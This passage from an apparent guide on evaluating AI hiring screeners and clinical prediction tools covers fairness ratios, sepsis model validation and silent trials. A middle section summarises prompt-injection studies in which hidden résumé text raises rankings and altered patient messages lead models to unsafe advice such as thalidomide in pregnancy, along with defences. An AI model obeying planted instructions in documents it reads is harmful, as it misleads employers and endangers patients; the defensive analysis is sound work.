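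Gaps by gender alone were rarer. The researchers found adverse impact against women in 1.75% of positions and against men in 0.1%. When they combined race and gender, they found adverse impact against Black women in 8.5% of the positions tested, and those positions received 44% of Black women's applications. The test for combined groups is somewhat stricter because it compares each group with the one selected most often, and the highest rate among many small groups is likely to be unusually high.

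Missing data on race limits all these results. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, sometimes because the employer did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers did not have applicants' names and did not guess their race. They expect their counts to be too low, because they missed some affected applicants and could not test positions where few people reported their race. That is reasonable for the counts, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, so the results show how often positions would fail a US test, not how often employers broke US law.

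Models that passed a fairness test before launch can fail it afterwards. One likely reason is that the people who apply for a particular job differ from the players in the test set, and pymetrics notes that the applicant pool can strongly affect results. The cut-off may also matter. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles but let clients choose other cut-offs, which can produce different ratios. An employer therefore needs to calculate the ratio for its own applicants, at its own cut-off, for each job.

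These calculations use existing records and take no reading time from recruiters, so they do not reduce the screener's benefit. But employers must ask applicants for their race and gender, and should store the answers where neither the screener nor the recruiter can access them.

### Finding qualified people among the rejected

The impact ratio compares the rates at which a tool selects applicants from different groups, but it doesn't measure whether the tool was right to reject the people it did. If a smaller share of one group has the required skills, an accurate tool will recommend a smaller share of that group. A tool with a ratio of 1.0 can still make errors, because it could select equal shares of two groups but choose the wrong people from one of them.

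An employer eventually learns how well its hires perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have performed. With the example screener, recruiters would see the same 300 qualified people on the shortlist whether the other 1,800 applications included 100 qualified people or 500. Bommasani and colleagues had the same problem with the pymetrics data, which contained no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

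To fill this gap, recruiters can read a random sample of the rejected applications. Suppose the employer gives 60 of its 600 reading places to a random sample of the 1,800 people whom the screener rejected. To make room, it drops the 60 lowest-scoring people from the shortlist, of whom 15 are qualified. Of the 1,800 rejected people, 100 (5.6%) are qualified, so the sample contains about three qualified people on average. The recruiters now read applications from about 300 − 15 + 3 = 288 qualified people. The benefit over a random selection falls from 200 to about 188, a retained benefit of 0.94.

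The benefit depends on which people the employer drops from the shortlist. Dropping 60 at random would lose about 30 qualified people and reduce the benefit to about 173. If recruiters could read 60 extra applications instead, the benefit would rise slightly, but reading would take 10% more time.

One sample of 60 reveals little. The estimate of 5.6% would have a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 11%. After ten openings for the same job, the employer has read 600 rejected applications, and the margin is:

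1.96 × √(0.056 × 0.944 / 600) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The employer can then estimate that 3.7% to 7.4% of the rejected applicants are qualified, or about 67 to 133 people per opening. Sampling only 20 applications per opening would retain about 98% of the benefit, but the employer would need 30 openings to reach the same precision.

The same sample can show whether the screener makes more mistakes with one group. Suppose the 600 rejected applications include 300 from each of two groups, and recruiters find 22 qualified people in group B and 11 in group W. A z-test gives 1.97, just enough to suggest that the difference is not due to chance, so even a sample from ten openings is barely large enough to detect a twofold difference.

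Group B might have more qualified applicants, so the employer also needs to know how many of them the screener found. If each opening has 900 rejected applicants from each group, these rates imply that the screener misses about 66 qualified people from group B and 33 from group W. If recruiters also find 140 qualified people from each group among the applications the screener selected, then it misses 66 of 206 qualified people in group B (32%) and 33 of 173 in group W (19%). Unlike the impact ratio, these figures measure mistakes directly, though they leave out the 60 people dropped from each shortlist.

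For the estimate to be reliable, a computer should draw the sample, because recruiters who choose "promising" rejections will overestimate how many qualified people the screener rejected. The sampled applications should also look the same as the others, since a recruiter who knows that the screener rejected someone may read less generously. A recruiter's judgement is also only an indirect measure of performance at work. If the employer hires some of the people it finds this way, it can compare their work with that of other hires, although collecting enough cases will take a long time.

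### A sepsis model that performed worse than its maker reported

Hospitals face a similar difficulty when they buy a model that a company has tested on other patients. For example, in 2018 Epic, whose software handles patient records at many American hospitals, released a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

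Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured how well the model ranked patients by using the AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the model scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that staff face about 109 alerts for each true case.

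Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. The researchers thought this definition was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, though they did not consider Epic's analysis wrong.

The model used antibiotics as an input, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection. An alert that follows the prescription may be correct but give the doctor no new information, so the Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

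A later study of nine hospitals found that Epic's sepsis model performed worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

### What changed in the second version

These results describe the original model. Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and that each hospital can train on its own records. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model's target is now Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

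The adoption figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the new version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems. Each system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The original model ran silently for comparison.

The new version was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But the original scored higher at its best site than the new version did at its worst, so the hospital made about as much difference as the update.

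| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC of new version | Cut-off that flags 60% of scored cases | Flagged patients who develop sepsis | Sepsis cases without a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

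A hospital can't copy another hospital's settings. Emory needed a cut-off of 37 to flag 60% of scored sepsis cases, while Michigan needed 14. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more patients with sepsis.

The last column matters because the new version can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases, so a cut-off that flags 60% of the remaining cases flags only about 42% of all cases. At Emory, such a cut-off flags 54% of all cases. A hospital that looks only at the AUROC would not notice the excluded cases.

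Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. A patient who stays for a week receives hundreds of scores, and a test that counts patients may count the model as correct if just one score passes the cut-off before sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC for the new version of 0.86 when counting hospital stays but 0.62 when counting individual scores, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Counting individual scores is closer to what a nurse experiences if the hospital shows every alert.

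Wong and colleagues also compared the new version's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each site. They found that differences mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major sign that other factors made the model work better or worse for any group. But the comparison used the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above those without it. Two groups can have the same AUROC even when a shared cut-off misses more cases in one of them, so a hospital should also count missed cases by group at the cut-off it uses.

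Other reviews that found Epic's tools performed poorly also have to be read with the model version in mind. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes an analysis of 22 studies that found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic reported. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That reply is fair for the sepsis model, although many hospitals still use the first version. The newer study did not measure the update's effect on deaths, so it does not show that the update saves lives.

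### Testing a tool silently on local patients

*AI as an intervention* explains that in a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on its current patients but hides the predictions from clinicians. The hospital can then compare the predictions with what happened to the patients without putting anyone at risk from a bad alert.

The hospital should first decide what counts as a case and make sure nobody changes the model during the test. It should then connect the model to live records, store every prediction with a timestamp, and wait for the outcomes. Live records matter because old ones may contain test results or diagnoses that staff entered only later. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists other things to check, including missing data, slow results, differences between groups of patients, and how often patients are unlike those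 the model was trained on. The hospital should also check calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome.

Hospitals have used this approach for several kinds of tool. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month test at a children's hospital, in which researchers compared a model's hidden predictions of length of stay with the actual stays for 1,052 admissions. In the British National Health Service, a tool that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays began the same way. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the findings helped the team choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety documents.

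A silent trial could have exposed the weakness of the first sepsis model before clinicians received any alerts. The 2021 study covered about ten and a half months, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and averaged roughly 250 sepsis cases a month. At that rate, one month of hidden scores would have been enough to tell an AUROC of 0.63 from 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range.

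Such a test is harder to run once a model is in use. Wong and colleagues say they would ideally have tested both versions silently in their 2026 study, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. Live alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, those orders can help the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis. The researchers found no clear change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

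Silent trials can't show whether clinicians will follow good alerts or ignore them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance on how to run these trials and large differences in how researchers describe and report them.

Silent tests also delay the benefit of a good tool. With the example clinic tool, each silent day allows 42 treatment errors that the tool could have prevented, or 210 over a five-day test. The clinic would still get 360/365, or about 99%, of the tool's first-year benefit. With a three-month test, it would get about 75%.

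Five days can be enough to measure the tool's overall accuracy. In that time it would flag 525 visits and leave 4,475 unflagged. Clinicians could review all the flagged visits, which include 300 treatment errors, and a random sample of 600 unflagged ones. The sample would contain about 27 errors, or 4.5%, give or take about 1.7 points. This implies about 200 missed errors among all the unflagged visits, so the clinic would estimate that the tool catches 60% of errors, with a plausible range of about 52% to 70%. But five days in summer will not show how well the tool works for patients with winter infections, so the clinic should keep reviewing some unflagged visits after launch. If it reviews 20 a day, it will have another sample of 600 after a month.

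The clinic should also divide the results by patient group. Suppose 20 of the 100 daily errors affect children, and the tool flags 6 of these and 54 of the 80 errors that affect adults. It still catches 60% of all errors, but only 30% of those that affect children, compared with about 68% of those that affect adults. If children account for 180 of the 895 unflagged visits each day, a random sample of 600 would include only about 120 of them. Drawing half the sample from children's visits would reduce the margin of error for children from about 4.8 percentage points to 3.0. The clinic would then need to weight the two halves by their real shares of visits to calculate the overall error rate.

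## Protecting the system from hidden instructions and false records

A tool that passes every test on honest cases can still fail when someone alters what it reads. Applicants write the résumés a screener judges, and a medical tool reads letters, notes and messages from people the clinic may not know. An outsider can plant an instruction for the model (prompt injection) in these documents, or false information such as a degree the applicant doesn't have. Defences against planted instructions often don't protect against false information.

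### How often applicants hide text and what they gain

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for text that software can extract but a human reader can't see. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company that took part in the study and uses the resulting detectors in its products. The main detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. More than 90% of these contained hidden qualifications, mostly lists of skills, but no hidden instructions. Some dated from 2019, before screening with language models was common, so those applicants were probably trying to get past keyword searches.

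Zhang and colleagues call 1% a lower bound on the share of résumés with hidden text, but their own checks suggest the true rate could be lower or higher. Their manual review implies that about 14% of the flags were wrong, which would reduce the rate to 0.9%. The reviewers also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that the detectors had passed, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in up to 3% of all the résumés that passed.

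The paper's abstract says the practice has become more common in the past one to two years, but in the dataset that covers the longest period, the rate rose from 0.6–0.8% before 2024 to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The rate also fell in the other dataset, but the estimated number of such résumés kept growing because total applications grew.

The hireEZ data did not show whether hidden text helped anyone get a job. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured its possible effect by asking two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. The researchers added a sentence to one résumé that either praised the applicant or gave the model ranking instructions.

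When all ten applicants had equal experience, the instruction moved the applicant who used it up 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 places with GPT-4o-mini. Praise worked just as well with DeepSeek-V3.2 but moved the applicant up only 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini. When five applicants had ten years' experience and five had five years', the instruction moved one of the less experienced applicants up 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2.

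The advantage of planting text shrank as more applicants did it. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal applicants, it nearly vanished once about eight in ten planted text. In practice, only about one in a hundred do, so an applicant who plants text has few rivals doing the same and could gain close to the maximum advantage. The size of the effect may differ for other jobs, larger groups and newer models.

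### Altered messages and false records in medicine

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a model, covering 12 clinical situations. In half of the conversations, a program added misleading context or fake evidence to the patient's message before it reached the model. The other half were controls.

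The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 altered conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so in all 36 of their altered conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. When asked a follow-up question two turns later, the models still gave the unsafe advice in 75 of the 108 conversations.

These models were small and cheap, so Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in one scenario. When given altered messages, the larger models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 conversations.

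The 94.4% is the success rate of an attacker who can already alter messages between the patient and the model. It does not measure how often attackers gain that access, which might require a malicious browser extension or plug-in. Such an attacker might also be able to change the answer on the patient's screen, which no safeguard inside the model would prevent. A clinic therefore also needs ordinary computer security, such as a short list of approved extensions. The simulation had no clinician who could have rejected the advice, so its results apply more to chatbots for patients than to tools for clinicians.

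Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, found that only 11 of 33 robustness studies used situations that could plausibly arise in routine care. They classed what appears to be an earlier version of Lee and colleagues' study as implausible because it relied on deliberate deception. This is a weak objection to a security test because attackers have no reason to follow clinical routine.

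A false statement in a medical record can mislead a model without any interception. For a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. According to HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, the researchers ran 20 models more than 3.4 million times on these notes, social-media posts and invented cases. A press release reposted in Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* puts the figures at nine models and more than a million prompts.

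With a neutral prompt, the models accepted the false claim in almost half of the tests on discharge notes, compared with nearly a third across all the material. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted false claims more than 45% of the time on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. The prompt asked the models to look for false information, so a tool that only summarises a note might miss more of it.

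A model with enough medical knowledge can recognise bad advice about cold milk. But a false allergy or an altered test result can look entirely normal, and no model can detect it from the note alone. Someone has to check the record with the laboratory, the pharmacy or the patient.

### Six defences, from the document to the score

The software can first turn each page into an image and pass on only the text visible in it. This removes hidden qualifications as well as hidden instructions, but not visible instructions or lies. The software may also misread an unusual layout, so the employer should keep the original next to the cleaned copy, as *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) recommends. The cost is low. Zhang and colleagues' detector, which compares page images with the extracted text, cost about 1.3 cents per résumé, or $32 for the example screener's 2,400 applicants.

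Next, the software can copy facts into fixed fields, such as job titles, dates and skills, and give the scoring model only those fields. An instruction about how to rank an applicant doesn't belong in any of these fields. Dates and choices from a list are safer than free text, which could carry an instruction through to the scoring model. But fixed fields don't stop false qualifications. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants put skills in hidden text because many screeners extract facts this way.

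In a clinic, each field should also record who supplied the fact and when, so that the tool can treat outside records as unconfirmed. Suppose 50 of the example clinic's 1,000 daily visits depend on an outside record, and the tool gives no advice on those visits until staff confirm the record. If staff never confirmed any of these records and treatment errors were spread evenly across visits, the tool would avert about 40 errors a day instead of 42, a retained benefit of 0.95.

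The third defence keeps instructions apart from documents. The prompt marks where the résumé or medical note begins and ends, and tells the model to treat everything in between as material to assess. The software must also remove any copies of those markers from the document, so that its author can't make it appear to end early. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared this method with filters on 104 invented documents, 72 of which contained planted instructions.

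| Defence in use | Attacks that changed the result |
|---|---|
| None | 72 of 72 (100%) |
| Removing wording that resembles an instruction | 44 of 72 (61.1%) |
| Removing content that a reader would not see | 24 of 72 (33.3%) |
| Both, plus correcting disguised characters | 12 of 72 (16.7%) |
| Separation only | 0 of 72 (0%) |

Barach got the zero from a simulated screener designed to ignore every instruction inside the marked area, and he acknowledges that a real model would obey some of them. He argues that separation would still work better than filters, but the simulation can't establish this because it assumes that separation works. The filter results are more informative, and they show that rephrased instructions can get past all the filters. However, the four planted texts that Barach's detector missed were all visible on the page, where a recruiter could notice them.

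Training can make separation more reliable. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* reports that training a model to ignore instructions in documents protected it better than prompts alone. The training may also make the model reject suitable applicants more often, so the employer should check for this. Separation does not protect against false claims, because the model is supposed to assess the claims in a document.

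The fourth defence is to give the model only the tools it needs. If a screener can only return a score, a planted instruction can't make it send emails or open other applicants' files, though it can still cause a wrong score. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, apply the same principle to hospitals. In their example, a discharge assistant can draft changes to a patient's medicines, but a clinician must approve the changes before they enter the record. They argue for this design but did not test it.

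Medical tools also need a check on the advice itself. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that with malicious instructions in the prompt, GPT-4o recommended a dangerous drug combination in 61% of cases, up from 1%, and GPT-4 did so in 81%, up from 0.5%. A separate program can check each suggested drug for interactions with the patient's other medicines, using a database that the model can't change. It should take the list of medicines directly from the pharmacy, because a list that passes through the model may be incomplete.

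Such a database would miss an interaction if the pharmacy's own list were wrong. It also wouldn't detect missing treatment. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 malicious instructions, it recommended vaccination in 4% of cases instead of 100%, and a check for drug interactions wouldn't catch that change. The evidence for the database is indirect, because the experiment measured how often a manipulated model gives dangerous advice, not how often a database would catch it.

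Finally, the software can score both the original and the cleaned copy and compare the results. Barach counts an attack as successful if, for example, it raises the score by more than 10 points out of 100. The comparison shows whether hidden text changed the score, but it misses planted text that survives the cleaning, because both copies then contain it.

The employer must also allow for chance variation in the scores. If the scores of identical copies differ by up to 4 points, a 3-point gap between the original and the cleaned copy could be chance, but a 20-point gap needs an explanation. Recruiters should see only the cleaned copy's score, so that the original score can't influence them.

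### What to do with a flagged application

Suppose 24 of the example screener's 2,400 applicants (1%) hide text in their applications, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 2,376.

| Applications | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hidden text | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Without hidden text | 24 | 2,352 | 2,376 |

More than half of the flagged applicants have done nothing wrong, even though the detector is correct about 99% of the time. Because honest applicants far outnumber those who hide text, a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

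Real detectors can do much better or much worse. Zhang and colleagues' manual review implies that their main detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of honest résumés, or about four here instead of 24. They also tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 1% of which contained hidden text. DataSentinel caught 87% of the hidden text but flagged nearly everything else too, and at that rate would flag about 2,300 of the 2,400 applicants. PromptArmor and PromptGuard caught only 7% and 5%, largely because they look for instructions and most hidden text contains none.

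To judge the harm of automatic rejection, it helps to know how much harm the hidden text would do if the employer did nothing about it. Suppose that hidden text always gets its author onto the shortlist, and that the 24 authors are as likely to be qualified as anyone else. Without the text, six of them would be shortlisted, three of whom are qualified. With it, all 24 are shortlisted, four of whom are qualified. The additional 18 displace the lowest-scoring people on the shortlist, a quarter of whom are qualified. The employer therefore loses 4.5 qualified people and gains one, and the benefit falls from 200 to 196.5.

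If the employer instead rejects everyone the detector flags, the false flags remove three qualified people from the shortlist. Rejection also removes almost three qualified people who hid text but would have earned a place without it. If one in five of their replacements is qualified, the benefit is about 196, so automatic rejection reduces the benefit about as much as the attack does.

If the employer cleans and rescores every application, a false flag does not harm the applicant, and the two applications the detector missed are cleaned too. The benefit returns to 200 if the cleaning works and leaves résumés without hidden text intact. Even if it damaged one in a hundred of those résumés badly enough that the applicant lost a place on the shortlist, the benefit would be about 198, or a retained benefit of 0.99. These differences are small because hidden text is rare, but automatic rejection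 also turns away 24 innocent people in each hiring round.

Cleaning alone gives applicants little reason to stop trying. Take someone with the average one-in-four chance of reaching the shortlist. Suppose the cleaning misses one planted text in ten, and that any text it misses works. Planting text then raises the person's chance to:

0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 100% = 32.5%

If the employer rejects everyone whose planted text it finds, the chance of success for applicants who plant text falls to 10%, so an average applicant does better by being honest. The penalty would not deter someone whose chance without planted text is below 10%. Excluding that person from later openings might, but it would also make a mistaken accusation more harmful.

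There is little evidence on deterrence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the recent fall in hidden text may be due to applicants' fear of being caught, but they did not test this.

A person should therefore decide whether to penalize an applicant. Barach recommends sending flagged applications to a reviewer with the evidence attached. In Zhang and colleagues' review, false flags came from decorative text, watermark fragments and unusual headers or footers. At two minutes each, a recruiter could check all 46 flagged applications in about an hour and a half. The recruiter could then ask applicants about any hidden text, since a résumé-writing service may have added it without their knowledge. If the example employer rejected only the confirmed cases, it would lose about two qualified people per round. It should announce the rule before anyone applies.

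## Preventing misuse by employers, insurers, software makers and sponsors

The people who run a hiring or medical recommendation system can misuse it more easily than an applicant who hides text in a résumé. An employer can add a rule that rejects older applicants, an insurer can treat a forecast of a patient's care needs as a limit on coverage, and a software maker can let sponsors pay to influence the system's recommendations. Filters for hidden text don't catch any of this, because these people have permission to change the settings.

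### A drug company's payment for an opioid alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free health-record software and earned some of its income from drug companies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The money came from the opioid maker's marketing department, whose staff also helped design the alert.

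According to the law firm Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020), the alert prompted the doctor to assess the patient's pain and, if the pain score was above a certain level, offered a menu of treatments that included "Opioid Therapy". Prosecutors said the two companies had added this option without regard to whether extended-release opioids suited the patient's condition.

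A doctor would have had little reason to object, because asking about pain is ordinary care and any menu of pain treatments has to list some options. The sponsor influenced the choice of trigger and options, and the doctor had no easy way to trace those choices to a payment.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to end the criminal and civil investigations.

| Part of the resolution | Amount | Subject | Status |
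|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Over $26 million | The payment for the opioid alert | Practice Fusion admitted that it sought and took kickbacks to influence opioid prescribing |
| Civil | About $118.6 million | False claims linked to the opioid alert, 13 other sponsorship arrangements, and false statements made to get the software certified | Allegations only, except for what the company admitted in the criminal case |

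The $145 million therefore covers more than one alert. The criminal fine for the opioid scheme was $25.4 million, about 25 times the payment. Prosecutors filed two felony charges but deferred the prosecution in return for the company's promises. The civil allegations go beyond what the company admitted, and include claims that drug companies chose the guidelines behind some alerts, set the criteria that triggered them and in some cases drafted the wording.

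The US Department of Justice says doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019. This doesn't show how many of those prescriptions the alerts caused, since some patients would have received the same drug anyway.

The agreement allowed sponsored alerts, but it required Practice Fusion to retain an independent oversight organisation, which had to approve each alert before the company could use it. Practice Fusion also had to publish documents about its conduct and report any evidence that other makers of health-record software had received similar payments.

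A ban on sponsored alerts would have been simpler, but it would also have blocked those that help patients. A vaccine maker might pay for a reminder that a patient is due for a vaccination, which could be good advice. An independent reviewer can approve that reminder and reject the opioid menu. However, the company pays the organisation that judges its alerts, which is a weakness. If the clinics that use the software could choose and dismiss the reviewer, it would be harder to influence.

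### Advertising next to clinical answers in 2026

Drug companies can also pay to advertise beside medical advice without changing the advice. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions using medical journals and guidelines, is free to health professionals registered in the United States. Advertising and venture capital fund it, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* (2026).

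OpenEvidence (2024) says in its advertising policy that its answer and advertising systems are completely separate, that it clearly marks advertisements and that advertisers cannot influence the answers. If it works as described, this separation would prevent a repeat of the opioid alert, because a sponsor could not choose when advice appears or what it recommends. But this is the company's own account, last updated in August 2024. Open Pharma's more recent article supports only the claim that the tool still depends on advertising.

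An outside tester could check whether advertising affects a medical system's recommendations by asking it the same clinical questions during a drug's advertising campaign and again after the campaign ends. If the system recommends the drug more often during the campaign, the tester should look for a connection between the advertising and recommendation systems. New research could also change the answers, so the tester should compare the results with those for similar drugs that were not being advertised at the time.

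Even if advertisements are kept completely separate from a tool's answers, an advertisement beside an accurate answer can still affect a doctor's choice. Ziegelstein argues in *Are Physicians Easy Prey?* (2026) that drug companies fund free clinical tools for the chance to influence doctors as they treat patients. The article appears on the blog of EBSCO, which sells clinical information and could benefit if doctors distrust free tools. To measure how advertisements affect prescribing, researchers would need to compare the prescriptions of doctors who did and did not see them.

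### Age limits in a hiring system

In 2022, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup, an online-learning company, alleging that it had programmed its hiring software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. HR Dive, citing the EEOC, reports that the software rejected more than 200 applicants this way.

One applicant found the rule by accident. The software rejected her immediately when she gave her real birth date. About a day later she reapplied, changing only her birth date to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. This was in effect a matched-pair test with a single pair, which would prove little about a model whose scores vary but is strong evidence of a fixed age limit.

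iTutorGroup denied the allegations but settled for $365,000, which is less than $1,825 for each rejected applicant. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, says the September 2023 settlement barred the company from screening by age or asking for a birth date before making a job offer. It also required training and new policies. The company had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so these terms would matter only if it started again. Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* adds that the company had to invite applicants it had allegedly rejected for their age in March and April 2020 to reapply, and to tell the EEOC about any new discrimination complaints.

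The alleged rule did not require AI, since any software that stores a birth date can check it against an age limit. Removing the birth date makes such a rule harder to write, but an employer could still estimate age from a graduation year or the length of a career.

### A care forecast and the end of insurance coverage

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses software called nH Predict to forecast how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. These forecasts can help families arrange equipment or care at home. But in a lawsuit, patients and their heirs allege that UnitedHealth used the forecasts instead of a doctor's judgement to end coverage.

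The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurer, says in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Plaintiffs spent up to $70,000 of their own money on continuing care, according to allegations reported in the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

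According to the complaint, the company also disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecast. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation in which the news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast. For a 20-day forecast, that is less than five hours. Such a target would make employees treat the forecast as a limit, because even if managers applied it to an average, an employee who extended one patient's stay would have needed to shorten another's.

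UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool this way. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process in three steps:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the forecast to help plan the patient's discharge and set dates for reviewing coverage.
2. At each review, the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a doctor called a medical director. A coordinator can't deny coverage.
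3. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and decides without relying on the forecast.

Even by this account, the forecast could affect the coverage decision. If the tool predicts 17 days instead of 30, the coordinator may schedule a review sooner, giving the insurer an earlier chance to end coverage. The medical director could then deny coverage without seeing the forecast. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set review dates by their own clinical judgement and that Medicare requires periodic assessments in any case.

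The widely quoted "90% error rate" is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the alleged share of appeals that patients won, and according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower than 90%. It could also be high, with almost all the errors uncorrected.

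The second figure comes from a Senate investigation, described in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and its nH Predict tool in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, it is unclear whether the tool's forecasts or naviHealth's other practices caused the increase.

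In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed the contract claims to proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool's goals, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth must also hand over performance and pay records for the staff who make care recommendations, but it does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules.

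In its latest ruling, on 1 September 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). It did not decide whether the allegations are true. The amendment concerned a "filed-rate" defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). This defence generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator, and the plaintiffs say they overpaid for their insurance. On 4 September, UnitedHealth Group again denied wrongdoing and argued that the case should not proceed as a class action (*Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026).

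### Seven controls and who could defeat them

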